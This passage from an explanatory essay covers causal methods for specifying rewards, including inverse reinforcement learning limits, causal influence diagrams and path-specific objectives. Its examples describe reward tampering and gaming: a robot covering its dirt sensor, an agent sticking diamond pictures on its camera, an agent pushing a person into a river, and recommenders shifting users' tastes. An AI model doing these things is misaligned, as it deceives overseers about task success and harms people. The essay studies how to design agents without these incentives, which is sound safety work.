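The graph can't single out one reward. Ng and Russell's basic result assumes that the observer knows every transition probability, which is more than a graph contains, yet the zero reward and shaped rewards still fit the observed behavior. So do rewards that differ only over things the person never encountered. If the room had no vase, the record of the person's behavior can't show whether they would have minded breaking one.

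A graph that also includes the causal parents of the reward would rule out many more reward functions, since the reward could then depend only on those parents. But then someone has already decided what the reward depends on, or has discovered it from a target such as the return.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using the environment's graph to constrain values directly. He rejects the view that people's preferences are beyond criticism. If someone learns that a headache pill has no effect, for instance, the value they place on taking it should no longer depend on whether they have a headache. To make this precise, he defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place:

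u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

His condition is that, once a variable's direct effects are known, the value it adds doesn't depend on any other variable except possibly its own causes. The total value then splits into one term per variable:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | direct effects of Xᵢ)

This can simplify the problem. A general value function for 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million entries, but if no variable has more than two direct effects, Vassend's bound is 160 entries.

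For the cleaning robot, leaving out the score because it only copies the reading, the sum is

u(vacuuming | dirt) + u(dirt | reading) + u(cloth | reading) + u(reading)

The condition excludes some odd preferences, such as minding dirt only while the sensor is uncovered, but it allows both of the preferences that matter here. Someone who wants a clean floor has a nonzero second term, someone who wants a clean reading has a nonzero last term, and both satisfy the condition with all other terms at zero. Vassend suggests using the condition as a constraint in inverse reinforcement learning but leaves that application to future work.

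Bareinboim and colleagues combine inverse reinforcement learning with a given causal diagram. They aim to find a policy that outperforms the expert. They can do this without identifying a single correct reward function, but they need some knowledge of the reward's form.

### Including the measuring process in the graph

The causal graph of the cleaning robot was still useful because it showed that the robot could affect the sensor with the cloth. A designer who sees this can mount the sensor where no cloth can reach it. This is the best reply so far to the argument that a correct graph does not settle what to reward, and researchers have developed it with causal influence diagrams.

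*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that contain decisions and utilities as well as chance variables for the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to a utility.

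Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this test to the process that produces the reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward that the agent receives. They also give the measuring process a variable of its own:

O = O(S; Θ)

S is the relevant state of the world, O is the observation on which the reward depends, and Θ describes how the observation relates to the state. For the cleaning robot, S is the dirt, O is the reading, and Θ is whether the cloth is on the sensor. In the paper's example, an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but it can also stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The path action → Θ → O → reward shows that it may have an incentive to do so.

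The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one variable may influence another. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for designs in which the dangerous path is missing. One design, taken from earlier work by Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that has just covered its sensor with a cloth should still believe that the floor is dirty, so it would get no reward for covering the sensor. The design works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations contain enough information about the dirt.

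A simpler protection exists if the robot also uses the sensor to find dirt, because covering the sensor then makes the robot worse at its job. Everitt and colleagues note that this protection disappears when the reward comes from a separate sensor.

Someone also has to decide what counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues define it as changing the relationship between state and observation beyond its "intended range of variation", so the answer depends on what the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera sees, which is normally acceptable. Holding a picture in front of the camera is normally not acceptable, even though the camera still works exactly as before.

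### Rewards that ignore a chosen path

Sometimes a designer can see an unwanted route but can't physically block it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes the agent's incentive to use it. The designer marks part of the state as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then trains on the effect of its actions on the return, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part.

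The calculation starts with a default action ā and a prediction of what the delicate variable Z would be after it, written Z_ā. For each action a that the agent might take, the method works out what would happen to everything else while holding Z at Z_ā. The resulting return is the agent's objective:

U(a, Z_ā)

For the cleaning robot, Z is the position of the cloth and the default is to do nothing, so the calculation always treats the sensor as uncovered. The same method can instead ignore the path through the dirt:

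| Action | Ordinary score | Ignoring the path through the cloth | Ignoring the path through the dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column produces a robot that vacuums, and the last column produces one that covers its sensor and never cleans. Both columns come from the same correct graph and the same formula, so a person has to choose which path to ignore, just as someone had to name the unwanted attribute in Wang and colleagues' invariance training.

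Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. When the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed, the short route appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long one.

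The agent can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. When the researchers made it act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average return to 1.43. They consider taking the path sensible, since it is already free by then.

With the cleaning robot, the same flexibility could cause a problem. Suppose the cloth falls on the sensor by accident and the method holds the cloth there. Every action then gives a "clean" reading, so the robot has no reason to vacuum. Holding the cloth at its original position, off the sensor, avoids this, so the designer has to choose a suitable default as well as a path.

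In a second test, simulated systems recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. A recommender can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues marked those tastes as delicate. They predicted how tastes would have developed by default in three ways: using random recommendations, using a simple rule, and assuming no change. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

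That remaining drift shows a limit of the method, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate variable but gives it no incentive to leave that variable alone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", so that actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to damage it. For example, a robot that gets no reward for covering its sensor may still pull the cloth down over it while vacuuming the curtains.

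The objective can also be difficult to compute. To compute what a covered sensor would read without the cloth, the trainer has to know how much dirt is on the floor. A simulator has that information, but in a real room the trainer may need a second measurement. Over several time steps, ordinary experiments generally can't identify the effect, because the calculation combines a world in which the agent took action a with the value of a delicate variable from a world in which it took ā, and no experiment can put the same room through both. Simulators can run both versions with the same random events.

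### Discovering the diagram from data

Everitt and colleagues draw their diagrams by hand, as do Farquhar and colleagues, who list discovering the graph among the unsolved difficulties because it is unclear how to divide the world into variables in real settings. Vassend's algorithm constructs influence diagrams automatically, but a person must first supply a causal graph and a list of the variables that have value in themselves. For each listed variable, the algorithm adds a value node with arrows from the variable and from its direct effects. There seems to be no known method from 2025 or 2026 that discovers such diagrams from data.

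Existing discovery methods could find some of the causal links. A robot that dropped the cloth at random for a few dozen rounds would produce enough data to reveal the arrow from cloth to reading, if someone had recorded the cloth's position. A similar experiment on a recommender might show that its choices change users' political views and that users with changed views click more often. But the experiment wouldn't show whether the company should treat those views as off limits. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding which parts of the state are delicate "a complicated ethical decision".
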